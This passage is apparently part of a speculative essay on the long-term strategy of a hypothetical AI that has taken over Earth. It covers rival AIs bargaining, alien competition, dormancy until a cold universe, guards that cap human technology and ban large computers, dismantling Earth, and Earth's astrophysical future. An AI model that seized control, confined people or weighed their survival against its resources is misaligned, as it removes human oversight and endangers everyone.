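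A rule is unlikely to affect every AI equally. Suppose a ban on heavy industry on Earth sets back an AI with factories in orbit by one month, and an AI with factories on the ground by three. If they started with equal resources and industry doubles every year, the second AI's share of their combined resources drops to 47.1%. It would probably refuse the ban unless the first handed over 2.9% of the total to make them equal again. A limit on the heat each AI may release on Earth might be easier to agree on, and satellites could check it by measuring the planet's infrared glow.

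AIs may be able to make firmer promises than people can. Two AIs might inspect each other's code, or jointly build a third AI that both trust to enforce their agreement. Nobody has shown that either method would work between systems this capable. An AI could show its rival one program and run another, and both could lose everything if the jointly built AI had a flaw.

The agreement would also have to come early. Waste heat becomes deadly after about ten doublings, so if industry doubled monthly, the AIs would have only about ten months to agree. Hanson argues that colonists can enforce rules on one another only while growth or innovation near Earth is rapid enough for later, richer expeditions to catch anyone who breaks away. Sandberg and colleagues are more hopeful. They think decisions made before launch could last even after the colonies lose contact, especially if those decisions are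 partly self-enforcing.

### Alien rivals

Aliens could set another deadline, even for an AI with no rivals on Earth. Sandberg models civilizations that appear at random and expand at nearly the speed of light until they meet. If λ is the number that appear per unit volume and time, their typical spacing is roughly λ^(−1/3), with distances in light-years and times in years. He recommends concentrating on targets at about that distance. Much closer regions probably have no rival claimant but contain little matter, while much farther ones will probably belong to someone else by the time a probe arrives. If civilizations are rare enough, their frontiers never meet, and the expansion of space is the only limit.

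Suppose that, without any delay, the AI's frontier would meet alien frontiers a billion light-years away in every direction. If both sides travel at nearly the speed of light, each year of delay moves the meeting point half a light-year closer. Ignoring the expansion of space, the AI loses about one part in 670 million of its territory a year, or one part in 8 billion a month. That is eight times the loss from expansion alone, but far less than the one part in 35 that it would lose to an equal rival on Earth. Fast-expanding aliens are also unlikely to be common nearby, since they would probably have taken over the solar system before humans evolved.

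## Earth during a wait of billions of years

Suppose an AI has launched its probes, left Earth intact and gone dormant until the universe is cold. Sandberg and colleagues wrote about dormant aliens but don't discuss what would happen to the aliens' home planet. This account of Earth's future is therefore mostly inference, based on their figures and on research on the ageing Sun.

### Why the Sun might keep shining

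Over 10 billion years at its present brightness, the Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^44 joules. That energy is equivalent to 1.35 × 10^27 kilograms of mass (E = mc²), or 0.068% of the Sun. Sandberg and colleagues take this as a typical share for other stars. An AI that could turn matter into energy would therefore keep more than 99.9% of its store even if it let every star burn during that time. They add that fusion makes heavier elements, which may be more useful than hydrogen for building computers.

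The figure leaves out the end of the Sun's life, when it will swell into a red giant and burn much faster. By the time it has shrunk to a white dwarf, the small, dense remnant of a dead star, it will have radiated away about 0.3% of its original mass, which is still a small loss for an AI that can use all of the matter. Sandberg, interviewed by Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Where are the aliens?*, gave a figure of 0.5%, which would be right for a star that burned all its hydrogen.

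Sandberg said that a civilization wouldn't put out stars if doing so took more energy than the stars waste. It would probably take far less. Dividing the Sun into pieces too small to burn takes at most about 3 × 10^41 joules in principle, which is 25 million years of sunlight and less than 0.0002% of the Sun's mass-energy. Even a method that wasted 99% of its energy would save more than it used. An AI that left the Sun shining would therefore probably either care little about the last fraction of a percent of the Sun's mass-energy or want the light for Earth. If Bennett and colleagues are right that waiting gains nothing until a civilization controls everything, an AI would have a reason to enclose the Sun at once.

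An AI limited to fusion would have a much stronger reason to act. Fusing all the Sun's hydrogen would release about 0.5% of the Sun's mass as energy, and the Sun will waste more than half of that before it dies. The AI could catch the light with a swarm of collectors, but it would have to store the energy for hundreds of billions of years. It would do better to lift gas off the Sun and keep it in bodies with less than about 8% of the Sun's mass, which are too light to sustain fusion.

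Without sunlight, Earth's surface would cool to about 35 K, warmed only by heat from the interior, and the air would freeze. Microbes near hot vents on the ocean floor might survive under the ice for a while, but people would need their own source of energy.

### Taking Earth later

Earth's matter would still be useful to the AI, and far more useful in the coldest era, but so would all other matter. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster contains 3.9 × 10^42 kilograms of planets, asteroids and other condensed matter. Earth's mass is about 1.5 × 10^-18 of that. Even within the solar system, the Sun holds about 4,500 times Earth's mass in elements heavier than helium.

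The AI also has no need to hurry, since a planet loses almost none of its mass over billions of years. The Sun radiates away the equivalent of Earth's mass every 44 million years. An AI that let it shine for the first billion years of the wait would lose more than 20 times Earth's mass, so it would be odd for that AI to insist on having Earth as well.

Once the probes have left, though, dismantling Earth no longer delays them. It would take about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, less than a billionth of the energy in Earth's matter. An AI that had linear values and did not care about Earth would have a reason to dismantle it eventually, however small the gain.

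An AI that had accepted a month's delay to protect Earth would already have given up billions of stars, so the rock in one planet shouldn't be enough to make it reverse that decision. The exception is an AI whose reason for sparing Earth no longer applied, for instance because it had kept people only to study them and had finished.

### Guards and their rules

Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping civilization to leave automatic systems running to stop its own members from starting early, keep out invaders, and prevent young civilizations inside its territory from reducing the territory's later value. One likely rule is a ban on launching self-replicating probes for large-scale settlement.

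People left on Earth would be one of those young civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues say the older civilization must either cap a younger one's technology or eventually let it join. They also suggest it might ignore small civilizations if its defences were strong enough. The AI seems less likely to ignore people in its own home system, because it would know exactly what they could build.

*Hidden universal expansion* gives a reason to stop even a small group from escaping. It argues that an expanding civilization would hide until it had surrounded its younger neighbours, so that they couldn't flee at a large fraction of light speed. One reader objected that a much stronger civilization would lose little by letting the neighbours go. The reply was that those who escaped would have billions of years to improve their technology, which could matter if defending territory in space is easier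 than attacking it. An AI from Earth wouldn't need to hide, since its probes would already be ahead of anyone who left later.

Sandberg suggested that guards might enforce the rules with small robots that act as "space police" and explain what is forbidden, or with a large asteroid that arrives without warning. He noted that humans could test for alien guards by building a self-replicating probe, but that this would be very risky. People who had lived through the AI's takeover would know about its guards, but their descendants 100,000 years later might not unless the guards reminded them.

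Ordinary life on Earth would hardly reduce the AI's resources. Humanity's present energy use is equivalent to about 7 tonnes of matter a year. Over 340 billion years, that would add up to less than half a billionth of Earth's mass. But if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the Sun's whole output in about 1,300 years, so the guards would have to impose a limit early in the wait.

A new superintelligence could threaten the AI much sooner than that. Guards couldn't prevent one just by watching for rocket launches, and might have to monitor or ban all large computers on Earth. People could still be healthy and comfortable under these rules, but they couldn't settle other stars or renegotiate with a sleeping owner. Guards built only to protect resources might not help in a famine or deflect a natural asteroid.

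### How long the biosphere would last unaided

Even if the guards never harmed anyone, the Sun would eventually make Earth uninhabitable. It brightens as it ages because fusion makes its core denser, which speeds up the fusion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use the formula

*S*/*S*₀ = 1 / (1 − 0.38 × *t*/4.55)

where *S*/*S*₀ is the strength of sunlight relative to today and *t* is the time from now in billions of years. Sunlight will be 9% stronger in one billion years and 20% stronger in two.

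The brightening Sun's effect on life depends on how the weathering of rock responds to warmth. Rain dissolves carbon dioxide from the air and reacts with rock, and the carbon ends up in limestone on the seafloor until volcanoes release it again. If warmth speeds up these reactions a lot, they will remove enough carbon dioxide to keep Earth cool, but plants will eventually starve for lack of it. If warmth has little effect on them, the carbon dioxide will stay in the air and plants will overheat.

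Estimates of how long the biosphere will last have grown. In 1982, Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that the photosynthetic biosphere had 100 million years left, because they assumed it would end when carbon dioxide fell to 150 parts per million. Ten years later, Caldeira and Kasting raised this to 900 million years by counting plants such as maize, which they thought could survive at 10 parts per million. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) finds that land plants could last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them.

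Haqq-Misra and Wolf ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional climate model, which warmed less under a brighter Sun than the simpler models in earlier studies. If plants die from a lack of carbon dioxide, they do so after 1.35 billion years with a minimum requirement of 10 parts per million, or after 1.84 billion with a minimum of 1. The lower minimum is a tentative guess based on cacti, which recycle their own carbon dioxide, and on water plants, which can use dissolved carbon. If plants overheat instead, most land plants die after 1.68 billion years, when the average temperature passes 50 °C, and the rest die after 1.87 billion, at 65 °C.

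The end could also come sooner. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite another three-dimensional model in which Earth starts to lose its oceans to runaway heating after about 1.1 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) accounts for seafloor reactions and random changes in volcanic activity, and concludes that a future lifespan of at least a billion years is still likely.

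| Event | Time from now | Share of a 340-billion-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Land plants die out | 1.35 to 1.87 billion years | About 0.5% |
| The last microbes die | Up to 2.8 billion years | 0.8% |
| The Sun starts to become a red giant | About 6.5 billion years | 2% |
| The background reaches 10^-8 K | 340 billion years | 100% |

An AI that spared Earth and then ignored it would still be waiting more than 330 billion years after the last microbe died.

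### Shading or moving Earth

The simplest remedy is a sunshade. Blocking a sixth of the sunlight would cancel two billion years of brightening, and people would have about a billion years to build the shade. An AI could also use part of its old Dyson swarm as the shade, if it arranged the collectors so that they didn't radiate their heat towards Earth.

Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001), in *Astronomical engineering*, propose moving Earth farther from the Sun. In 6.3 billion years, the Sun will be about 2.2 times as bright as it is today, and Earth would have to be 1.5 times as far away to receive the same amount of sunlight as now. Moving it there would take 8.7 × 10^32 joules, which is the Sun's output over 26 days.

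Most of the energy needed to move Earth outwards would come from Jupiter. A large icy body of about 10^19 kilograms would come from the outer solar system and pass just in front of Earth. Its gravity would pull Earth forward, widening Earth's orbit and taking energy from the icy body. The body would then fly past Jupiter to regain that energy and return to the outer solar system, where small course corrections would prepare it for another trip. About a million passes, one every 6,000 years on average, would be enough. Each would move Earth about 75 kilometres outwards, and by the end Jupiter would be about half a percent closer to the Sun.

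Korycansky and colleagues estimate that the operators themselves might have to supply only 10^29 joules, which the Sun gives off in less than five minutes. The scheme could keep the biosphere alive for up to five billion more years. But the icy body would pass about 3,600 kilometres above Earth's surface, and a collision would kill everything except perhaps bacteria. If each of a million passes had a one-in-a-million chance of collision, the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per pass would have to be less than one in 100 million.

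The passes would probably also pull the Moon away, unless some were aimed at bringing it along. They could change the length of the day, though alternating between passes on the way towards the Sun and on the way back could cancel the effect. Earth's new orbit might also disturb other planets.

This plan needs heavy industry in the outer solar system and the ability to steer objects that could destroy a planet. Guards would have good reason to forbid people to have either. A strict limit on human technology could end the biosphere, unless the guards did the work themselves or allowed a sunshade.

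### After the Sun

None of these methods would preserve Earth through a full wait, because the Sun won't last that long. As a red giant, the Sun will lose mass, so its gravity will weaken and Earth's orbit will widen. But Earth will also raise a tide on the swollen Sun, which will drag the planet inwards. *The evolution and delivery of rocky extra-solar materials to white dwarfs* (2024) predicts that the Sun will engulf Mercury, Venus and probably Earth. In *Population synthesis of exoplanets accounting for orbital variations due to stellar evolution* (2023), Earth escapes and ends up 1.92 times as far from the Sun as it is today. That model leaves out tides, but its Sun swells so little that tides probably wouldn't change the result. *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases* (2026) describes Earth's exact fate as still uncertain.

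If the Sun engulfed Earth, the AI would lose most of the planet's matter long before it planned to use it. Even if Earth escaped, the Sun would become a red giant thousands of times as bright as it is today and melt Earth's surface.

The AI could also remove gas from the Sun, which would keep it from brightening and make it last longer. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that this could narrowly save Earth from being engulfed. An AI limited to fusion would also benefit because it could save the removed gas as fuel for later. If the AI left a small star burning, that star could last for trillions of years, but Earth would have to move much closer to stay warm.

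An AI could also replace the Sun with artificial light. Supplying as much energy as Earth now absorbs from sunlight, for all 340 billion years, would require converting 1.4 × 10^19 kilograms of matter entirely to energy. That is about two millionths of Earth's mass, or roughly the mass of one of the icy bodies in the plan for moving Earth. Machines would also have to recycle carbon, because Earth's interior would cool and its volcanoes would stop erupting.

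The AI would lose very little by doing this, but it would have to want a living Earth enough to maintain one. Even then, the people it had spared would have no human descendants by the time it woke, unless someone prevented them from evolving. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, roughly a millionth of the wait.
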